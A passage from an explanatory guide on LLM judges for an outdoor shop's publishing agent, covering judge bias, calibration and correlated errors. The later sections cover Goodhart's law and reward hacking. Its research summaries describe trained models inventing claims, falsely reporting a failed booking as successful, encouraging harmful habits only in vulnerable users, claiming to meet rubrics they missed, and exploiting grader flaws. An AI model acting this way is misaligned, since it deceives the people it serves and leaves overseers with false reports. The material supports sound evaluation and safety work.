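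On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people had, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Correlation doesn't measure this 219-point gap, because taking the same number of points off every essay leaves the correlation unchanged. Llama's scores correlated at 0.50 with the human marks and Claude's at 0.53, and all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

Trained human raters differ much less than LLM judges. Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays, each with marks from two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges would spread more widely than two people anyway, but after adjusting for this, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

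When a judge is used as a gate, its severity determines how many posts get through. Two judges could rank the shop's posts identically, but with a threshold of 3 out of 5, one might reject 5% of them and the other 40%.

Sunkavalli tested calibration as a remedy. People score a set of anchor essays, and the operator corrects the judge's later scores by the average difference between its scores and theirs. Ten anchors cut the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167, and 100 anchors cut it to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about particular essays.

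Calibration had a larger effect on pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, and taking the human marks as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. An operator that calibrates a strict gate should likewise expect fewer good posts to be blocked but more bad ones to reach readers.

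A single correction to a judge's scores also fails when the judge's severity varies with quality. Relative to the human marks, the judges were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones on two of the four sets of English essays, and more generous to strong essays on another. If a judge with the first pattern screened posts before publication, it would be most lenient towards the posts it should block.

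The essay figures don't transfer to a shop's posts. They didn't even transfer between tasks within the study. When Sunkavalli had the judges give the Portuguese essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity moved by more than three-quarters of a standard deviation. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed the order of the judges by harshness, though rewording the Portuguese one barely did. Nearly all the essay judges were stricter than people, but *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found GPT-5.4 slightly more lenient than three human raters about the correctness of a university chatbot's answers. The shop can still use the method on its own posts, repeating the test whenever somebody edits the rubric.

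### Version changes

Upgrading a judge changes its severity as well. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays.

| Change of judge | Average change in score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

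The second Sonnet upgrade moved scores by 13% of the scale, in the opposite direction to the first, so an operator can't predict the next change from the last one. That shift was 0.74 of a standard deviation of the human marks. If the scores of the shop's judge follow a bell curve and fall by 0.74 of their own standard deviation, the judge will reject about 330 posts a week instead of 118 with no change in the posts, and someone reading the weekly report would probably blame the agent.

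Operators don't always choose when to upgrade. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when its provider restricted it as a legacy model. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so some of the measured changes may come from the platform's software rather than the models.

A small, fixed set of texts can reveal such a shift. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, without human labels. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Recalibrating the new Sonnet with 100 human-scored anchors removed the shift on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

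The shop should store numerical scores for this purpose. If its judge returns only "accept" or "reject", it will reject only two or three of 20 ordinary posts, which is too few to show much.

Judges' agreement with people changed in four of the five cases, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction that upgrades would change severity but not agreement. An operator that tracks only agreement may therefore notice a large change but won't learn whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient.

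### Repeated calls and halo

An LLM judge can give the same post different scores on different runs. Averaging several runs made scores steadier in the essay audit, but they varied little to begin with. Nine of the 12 judges met a common standard of consistency with one call, and the other three needed two.

Averaging repeated calls to the same judge doesn't bring its score much closer to the right answer. The variances Sunkavalli published imply that a randomly chosen judge's score for an essay typically lies about 98 points from the average across judges with one call, and 92 with three. No number of calls would bring the distance below 88, because the rest comes from the judge's severity and its particular reactions to each essay. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge's error was larger than the difference between two trained raters.

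Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. An operator that can set it to zero gets much of the consistency that extra calls would provide, without paying for them.

A judge that gives consistent verdicts may still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, almost always repeated its verdict when shown the same comparison again. It also chose the answer in one position 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions.

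Halo is a different fault, in which a general impression of a text affects the scores for separate qualities. A charming joke might raise a post's score for accuracy. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between the judges' scores on the exam's five criteria after allowing for each essay's overall quality. The median correlation was 0.31 when the judge gave all five scores in one call, and fell to 0.16 when it scored each criterion in a separate call.

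This exploratory test used 125 essays and six of the cheaper judges, one of which didn't improve. The remaining halo may be no worse than a person's. When judges and trained raters scored the same qualities of the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two raters, though Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved.

Separate calls are worth paying for in a gate where one criterion can veto a post. If the shop asks for tone and safety scores in the same call, a well-written post about cooking inside a tent could get a better safety score than it deserves. The study did not include safety scores, but the shop could test this by scoring about fifty posts with a single call and again with separate calls.

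### The first option and the longer text

When an LLM judge compares two texts, its choice can depend on which one comes first. Norman and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which swapping the order changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts. In their own tests the median was lower, at 9% on general questions and 17% on harder ones.

The 21 judges also varied widely in how evenly they chose between the two positions. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of an even split. GPT-5.4 was eight points off and Gemini 2.5 Flash more than 12, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly balanced. Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning in the models that have it, which may have affected the results.

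A judge's good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, yet Norman and colleagues found the same model less than five points from balance. Long texts can be even harder to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one set when the order of the two texts was swapped.

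The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a conflict as a tie, as Bhat and colleagues did for advertising ideas. In an earlier test that Norman and colleagues cite, swapping the order raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. But it doubles the number of judgments, and for GPT-5.2 on those long texts, more than half the comparisons would end in ties. Swapping also doesn't correct a judge that picks the worse text in both orders.

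Order matters when the shop uses a judge to choose between two headlines, and perhaps when the rubric lists its possible answers in a fixed order. A gate that checks one post at a time can't favour a post for being listed first.

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer text in the 21 LLM judges they tested. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Warnings about this preference were standard in 2023, when studies attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to length and style. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still includes the warning.

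This result is weaker than it looks because it comes from one prompt for comparing two answers, and the answers differed in more than length. A judge that favours padding could still show no correlation if the longer answers were otherwise a little worse. A controlled test would add a sentence that adds no information to a post and score both versions. The shop should run that test before it follows the textbook's advice and tells the judge to penalise unnecessary length, since the instruction could create a bias against long posts where none existed.

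### Judges and their own model family

A shop may well use models from the same company to write and judge its posts. Research from 2023 and 2024 reported that LLM judges rated their own output too highly. Later work questioned how much of this was bias, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove both writing style and quality from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models wrote nothing, so no judge could recognise its own prose, although each model's choices followed a pattern. All ten then scored the 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one.

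Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly, so the gap may reflect their quality rather than favouritism. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the average advantage judges gave their own selections was 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Including them raises it to 0.18, though an alternative calculation that lets the effect differ between judges again finds no significant preference.

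Next the researchers told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made it. In a repeat with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

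An operator can avoid this effect by not telling the judge who wrote the text. An agent that asks itself to review "your draft" before publishing includes the label that raised the scores.

Hiding authorship may not stop LLM judges from favouring their own prose. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models answered medical questions and ranked the answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even after adjustments for presentation order and judges' generosity. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Withholding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

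The two results are compatible. Medical answers make factual claims, and a model that gets a fact wrong when answering will probably also accept the error when judging. If this explanation is right, the risk for the shop is that the judge shares the agent's factual errors, rather than that it favors its own writing. For example, if the agent wrongly treats a certain gas stove as safe in a tent, a judge built on the same model is likely to agree.

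Most other recent tests found little or no preference for a model's own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports shifts of +3.8%, +2.6% and −2.8% for three families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in any of three families after adjusting for real differences in quality. *CAREBench* (2026), which grades responses for risks to children, found no strong pattern of leniency. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study that found same-family preference in grading against a rubric, the method the shop's judge uses. Choosing a judge from another developer is an easy precaution, but it helps only if that developer's model makes different mistakes.

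### Panels that share their errors

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether judges built differently make different mistakes. They compared three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which work like classifiers and write no text. All five graded material from seven public benchmarks against the same criteria.

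The researchers then selected the 84 most confident errors that one decision model, Jev, made on criteria with several levels. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Based on how the judges usually answer similar items, about 50% would have repeated it if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive LLMs also repeated most of the errors, as did judges that saw the whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time.

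A panel catches fewer bad posts when its judges share errors. Suppose the shop uses three judges, each with a catch rate of 70%, and blocks a post if any one of them rejects it. In a week with 30 bad posts, each judge misses nine. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same post only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so the panel misses about one post that week. If six of the nine misses are the same for every judge and only the rest are independent, the panel misses about six.

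| Gate | Bad posts caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| One judge | 21 |
| Three judges with independent errors | 29 |
| Three judges that all miss the same six posts | 24 |

With the shared errors, a hundred judges would still catch no more than 24 bad posts, but false alarms would keep increasing as judges were added. One judge with a 10% false alarm rate would hold back 97 good posts a week. Three such judges, if their false alarms were independent, would together hold back 263.

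Averaging scores has a similar limit. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, the average of n equally accurate judges is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent judges, and no panel of any size is worth more than two.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, taking the median verdict of several judges never clearly beat the most accurate single judge. They also simulated a cascade, in which a decision model graded everything and passed its uncertain cases to an LLM. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, and using the same three LLM judges, the cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, though it often cost less than half as much as the best LLM judge. In *CAREBench*, giving more weight to the judges that matched people better raised the panel's kappa modestly, from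 0.50 to 0.55.

Some of the shared "errors" may be faults in the labels or the rubric. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of them. The human raters may also have followed conventions that nobody wrote into the judges' criteria. Similarly, if a shop's owner never puts puns in safety advice but has never said so, every judge will accept the same puns, and their agreement will make that verdict look reliable. Adding the missing rule to the rubric might help more than adding another judge, though Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test that.

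### Machine-written text

Students wrote all the essays in Sunkavalli's audit, whereas a publishing agent's judge reads text by another model. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on both human and AI writing, using 45 solutions to 15 German law problems. For each problem, a person wrote one solution, a person using AI wrote another and an LLM alone wrote the third. Three people and an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each solution without being told its origin.

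The judge's scores for reaching the correct legal result correlated with the human grades at 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.62 on machine-written ones. For overall scores, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.64. The researchers also tested whether the judge could replace a human reviewer, using the grade from each problem's author as the standard. The judge did at least as well as three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions but matched none of them on machine-written ones. Five other judges showed a similar drop.

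This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is very small. With 15 machine-written solutions, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.16 to 0.86, which includes 0.76. The other five judges graded the same solutions, so their results add less confirmation than they seem to. The machine-written solutions may also have been closer to each other in quality, which would lower the correlation even if the judge was just as accurate.

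Still, there is a plausible reason to expect the drop. Nagl and colleagues found that some LLM solutions were well organised and fluent but argued from the wrong legal rule. An agent's bad posts may likewise be confident and neatly structured but make a false claim about a helmet, whereas a student's weak essay usually has other signs of weakness.

*BenGER* offers no tested remedy, but it gives the shop another reason to calibrate its judge on the agent's own posts rather than on old posts by employees. The calibration set should include fluent posts with factual mistakes.

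## What happens when an agent is optimised for engagement

Suppose the outdoor shop's owner finds that last year's posts with more clicks also brought in more customers who bought again. She can reasonably use clicks to compare those posts. If she then tells the agent to maximise clicks, it will try whatever raises them, including things the old posts rarely did. For example, it may leave out the price so people have to click to find it. Clicks then rise without any increase in second purchases, and last year's correlation breaks down. Once someone uses a measure as a target, it stops tracking what it stood for. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

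An agent can raise its score by writing many drafts and publishing the highest-scoring one, or by rewriting a post until it passes the gate. A developer can also train the model on past scores so that its first draft scores well. Meta used click data to train a model that writes advertising text, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on users' ratings.

### Four ways a metric can fail

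David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them.

| Form | How the metric fails | In the outdoor shop |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The metric contains noise, so the highest score is partly luck | The draft with the most predicted clicks is good, but not as good as its score |
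| Extremal | The metric and the goal separate at extreme values | Shorter posts used to sell better, so the agent cuts them to three words |
| Causal | The metric and the goal rise together, but raising the metric doesn't raise the goal | Loyal customers comment a lot, so the agent provokes comments from strangers, who buy nothing |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the metric | Prize hunters use automated accounts to comment on giveaways, so the agent runs more giveaways |

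*Embedded Agency* treats the regressional form as probably the easiest to correct, because the shop can estimate the noise and discount high scores to match. The extremal form is harder to foresee, since last year's records contain few three-word posts. The shop would need an experiment to detect the causal form. It could, for example, provoke comments on a random half of its posts and compare sales. Adversarial failure may begin only after outsiders work out what the agent responds to, so a metric could work for months before it fails.

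### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

The arithmetic of the regressional form is fairly simple. Suppose the agent writes 100 drafts of one post, and a model predicts how many returning customers each will bring. The prediction is a proxy:

proxy = true value + noise

Suppose drafts bring ten returning customers on average, with a standard deviation of two, and predictions of that number have independent errors with the same standard deviation. Both follow a bell curve. The draft with the highest prediction out of 100 will then be predicted to bring about 17 customers, but will bring about 13.5 on average. Only half of its predicted advantage over an average draft is real, because a draft reaches the top partly by being good and partly through a lucky error.

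Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When the value and the noise both follow a bell curve, the real share of the advantage is

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

This share is one half when the noise and the true value have equal variances, and one tenth when the noise has three times the standard deviation of the true value. The shop still gains from choosing the top draft in either case, and with noise of this kind it gains more by choosing from more drafts.

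That changes if the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the prediction is exactly right for 98% of drafts. For the other 2%, perhaps because the draft mentions a celebrity, it is too high by far more than any real difference between drafts. Among 100 drafts, there is an 87% chance of at least one such error. When that happens, the draft with the largest error is chosen, and on average it is no better than a draft picked at random.

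The table shows the average real gain from publishing the top draft, in standard deviations of the true value.

| Number of drafts | Bell-curve noise, equal variance | Rare but enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

When the engagement measure has enormous errors, writing more drafts makes the published post worse, because the agent has more chances to find an error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless and strong when it does damage. The example above is a case of the weak law, because the errors fall on good and bad drafts alike. If the largest errors fell mostly on drafts with false claims, which people click on,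 the top-scoring draft would be worse than an average one.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this effect in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on the labels it produced, then optimised a writing model to score well on these proxies.

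They measured optimisation by how far the writing model's output had moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares how probable the new model's outputs are under the new model and under the old one, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed two curves:

choosing the best of n drafts: R = d(α − βd)

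reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and larger proxies did better. In the first curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The researchers fitted this curve to choices among up to 1,000 drafts, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it on up to 60,000. Under the simple bell-curve model, the gold score would never fall, so ordinary noise alone can't explain the fall.

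Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Current models may need fewer comparisons, but a shop that trains its own click predictor on a few hundred pairs of posts should test it before letting an agent optimise against it.

Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length, a common shortcut to a high score, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. By 2026 researchers had found the same rise and fall when an LLM judge scores answers against a written rubric.

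### Moloch's Bargain

The experiment closest to a publishing agent's work appeared in October 2025. The researchers reported that models became less honest as they got better at winning an audience, a trade-off they called Moloch's Bargain. They trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in every task.

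GPT-4o-mini simulated members of the audience, each described by a short biography. For each one, it read two texts and chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the writing model on the texts that the audience preferred. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict what audience members would think of the texts. GPT-4o then checked the output with five yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call probes.

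The table gives the share of texts that each probe flagged, before training and after training with text feedback.

| Probe | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.22% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
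| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. Qwen's disinformation rate on social media had the largest relative increase, at 189%, or 3.1 percentage points. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 29%, although its posts also became more popular with the audience. If the shop's agent changed as Qwen did, posts with invented numbers would rise from about 17 a week to 48. An audit of fifty random posts would on average find one before the change and two or three after it, so the owner could easily miss the increase in any one week.

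Other increases are too small to mean much. Most of the published rates correspond to whole numbers out of 1,024 texts. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14%, or about three more pitches per thousand. Across three runs of the untrained model, the number of flagged pitches ranged from 18 to 26.

The abstract describes the gains as a 6.3% increase in sales, 4.9% in vote share and 7.5% in engagement. These are excess win rates, meaning how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's text scored when the audience compared it with the original model's. A 6.3% gain means that simulated customers, who had to pick one of two pitches, picked the trained model's 56.3% of the time, not that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

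Two of the abstract's three pairings also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing paired with it comes from Llama with text feedback, where the sales gain was 5.9%. For elections, the 4.9% gain comes from Llama with text feedback, but the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, where the gain was 2.4%. The social media figures all come from one run. When paired correctly, most of the results still show harmful behaviour rising along with success, but larger gains don't consistently come with larger rises in dishonesty. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose most, by 57%, in a run where its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a point.

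The flagged texts cannot explain most of the gains. On social media, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons, 7.5 points above an even split. Even if every additional post with an invented number won, and would otherwise have won half the time, those posts would account for only 1.6 of the 7.5 points. For Llama's sales pitches with text feedback, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 of 5.9 points. The rest of the gains came from texts that the probes did not flag. Some of those may be exaggerated in ways the probes don't cover, such as adding "high-quality materials" to a description that doesn't mention quality.

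The probes are narrow. The disinformation probe checks only whether a text adds numbers that its source doesn't contain, so it flags true numbers from elsewhere and misses false claims that add no numbers. The researchers tested each probe against human labels on 20 texts, half of them harmless. Even a probe that classified all ten harmless texts correctly could have a false alarm rate of up to about 26%. A rate of 1% would be enough to account for over 40% of the flags on Llama's original sales pitches.

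The choice of simulated audience also affected the results. When the researchers replaced the biographies with random combinations of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still increased on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three of the four training runs. The researchers acknowledge that real readers might punish invented facts because readers can check facts elsewhere.

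One of the simulated results was also tested on people. Thirty-eight paid participants compared sales pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported significance test assumes that every choice was independent, although 19 people judged each pair of pitches. If choices on the same pair had a correlation of about 0.15, the result would no longer be statistically significant.

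The purchase test supports the claim that training with simulated customers can teach a model to write pitches that people prefer. It provides almost no evidence about deception, because at a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 new pitches would contain anything the probe flags. Nobody spent money, and the researchers did not run a human test for votes or likes.

### Training on approval and persuasion

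The models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) behaved much worse. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the model tried to book a flight and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit and rewarded encouragement. The model had started with ordinary safety training, but it learned within a few rounds to encourage the habit.

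The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change. The tasks were designed to reward such behaviour, and the experiment had no real users. But it shows how an average can hide harm when an agent adapts its output to each reader, as the shop's agent might in marketing emails. If the agent put unfair pressure on 2% of recipients, a random sample of fifty emails would have a 36% chance of including none sent to them. The shop should therefore take a separate sample of emails to the customers who respond most, because they are the most likely to have been pressured.

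*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) also used simulated users to train its models. It addresses the same concern as Moloch's Bargain but isn't a replication. Two small Qwen 3 models played the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence, and the only substantial reward was for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Because the evidence was fixed, a grader could identify invented claims much more reliably than in open-ended advertising.

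After 100 training steps, the smaller model raised a sceptical juror's belief in guilt from 10% to 96%. Before training, it had raised it to 59%. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained on. Logical arguments were also associated with persuading the juror, but the reward was the same for logic and fabrication.

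Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether the invented claims were true. Models accepted the same set of invented claims as fact more often as training progressed, and even more often when asked in the middle of the trial. An operator that trains its agent for persuasion therefore shouldn't rely on that agent to check its own posts.

### Learning to satisfy a rubric

An agent can also game a rubric, although rubrics seem safer than clicks because they name the qualities the operator wants. It can exploit a grader that misapplies the rubric, or satisfy a correctly applied rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, with an LLM judge awarding credit for each criterion. Three stronger models from different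 developers graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Among the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With the more accurate judge GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic. Under a rubric that rewards stove safety advice, the shop's agent could learn to end every post with "Always cook safely" and never mention carbon monoxide.

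A better judge didn't solve the second problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of faults, so longer answers with more claims scored well. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a plausible but unproven explanation, and they trained only once in each setting.

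The simplest trick was to claim success. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly stated that its answers met the rubric even when the requested derivation was missing. Late in training, all eight of its answers received full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between them. The shop should grade a statement like "all claims checked against the catalogue" as part of the text and not accept it as evidence that the claims were checked.

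To study how models find faults in a judge, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases and could then observe when the model began to exploit them. An operator could run a similar test in a closed account by telling its judge to favour posts that mention dogs, then checking whether the weekly report shows the resulting increase in those posts.

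### Remedies and their costs

A common precaution is to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point by penalising KL divergence in the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. An operator that rents its model can't apply such a penalty, but it can limit how many drafts the agent chooses from. When an agent publishes the best of n drafts, the KL divergence is at most about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for four drafts and 3.6 for 100.

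To know when to stop training, the operator needs a metric that the agent doesn't train on. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and every 20 steps they also graded it with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o-mini's scores alone would have given no reason to stop. On medical questions, they kept rising to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

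Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. With this dropout, the largest Qwen model they trained finished near 53% on science questions, compared with 46% without it. Its peak was nearly 70%, so dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Their results suggest that stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did, though the peak is slightly overstated because it is the highest of about thirty noisy scores. Checking the withheld metric very often and keeping the best result each time makes that metric another target.

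Penalties for misconduct worked better than instructions. Wei and colleagues gave their models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable persuasion, and in some runs first trained them on clean examples. Both reduced misconduct at first, but the models quickly returned to it when rewarded only for persuasion. When they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misconduct in a trial, the number of types fell by more than half, but persuasion improved by only about 27%, much less than without penalties. Combining the penalties with clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini gave a better balance between persuasion and misconduct.

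The size and form of a penalty matter. A type of misconduct that raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points would still have been worth using. The penalty also applied only once per type, so a model that had invented one claim could invent five more without further penalty. That may partly explain why coercion declined more than distortion. One auditor, a Qwen 3.5 model, set the penalties and counted the remaining misconduct, and the same model also played the juror. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from learning what the auditor misses. Training the models to detect invented claims made them almost perfect at detection but left their misconduct nearly unchanged.

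An operator can also forbid certain outputs by removing them from the training data. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about reservations and began to talk users out of making them. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which made the problem harder to see. If the shop's gate blocks false "last chance" offers, the owner should check whether the agent has switched to "You may not see this price again".

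Another option is to repair the rubric before training, which *RubricArmor* (2026) describes as a complement to measures taken during training. In the shop, that would mean adding criteria for what a post must not do and testing them on posts written to exploit the old rubric. The owner should also hide some measures from the agent, such as her own verdicts on a random sample and the number of second purchases. Hiding the purchase count takes some care, because an agent with a login to the sales dashboard can look it up.

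## Field experiments and long runs as tests of goal alignment

The shop owner wants customers to buy a second time, which happens months after a post goes out. Before then, people see the post, some of them click, and some of those buy. A few buy again, and even fewer trust the shop enough to refer a friend. She can measure something at nearly every step. The early steps give her far more data, but the later ones are closer to what she wants.

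### From a view to a second purchase

Suppose 100,000 people see the shop's posts in a week. Of these, 2,000 click, 60 place a first order, and 15 buy again within six months. The owner wants to compare two styles of post with a randomised experiment (an A/B test). The experiment randomly assigns each person to one style, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the style.

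To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in an outcome with rate p, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

people. The table applies this to a 10% improvement, such as a rise in the click rate from 2% to 2.2%.

| Outcome | Share of viewers | People needed in total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 2% | 157,000 | Under two weeks |
| First purchase | 0.06% | 5.3 million | About a year |
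| Second purchase | 0.015% | 21 million | About four years, plus six months' wait |

These times assume 100,000 new viewers every week, which is optimistic for a small shop. Trust is even harder to measure because no single event shows it. The owner could count complaints, unsubscribes and visits from people who type in the shop's address, but these are only indications of how much people trust the shop.

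She can test repeat purchases more easily by starting with people who have already bought once. The shop gains about 1,560 first-time buyers in six months. If she randomly assigns each of them one of two styles of follow-up email, she could detect a rise from 25% to about 31% in the share who buy again. This would test the emails but not the posts that attracted the buyers.

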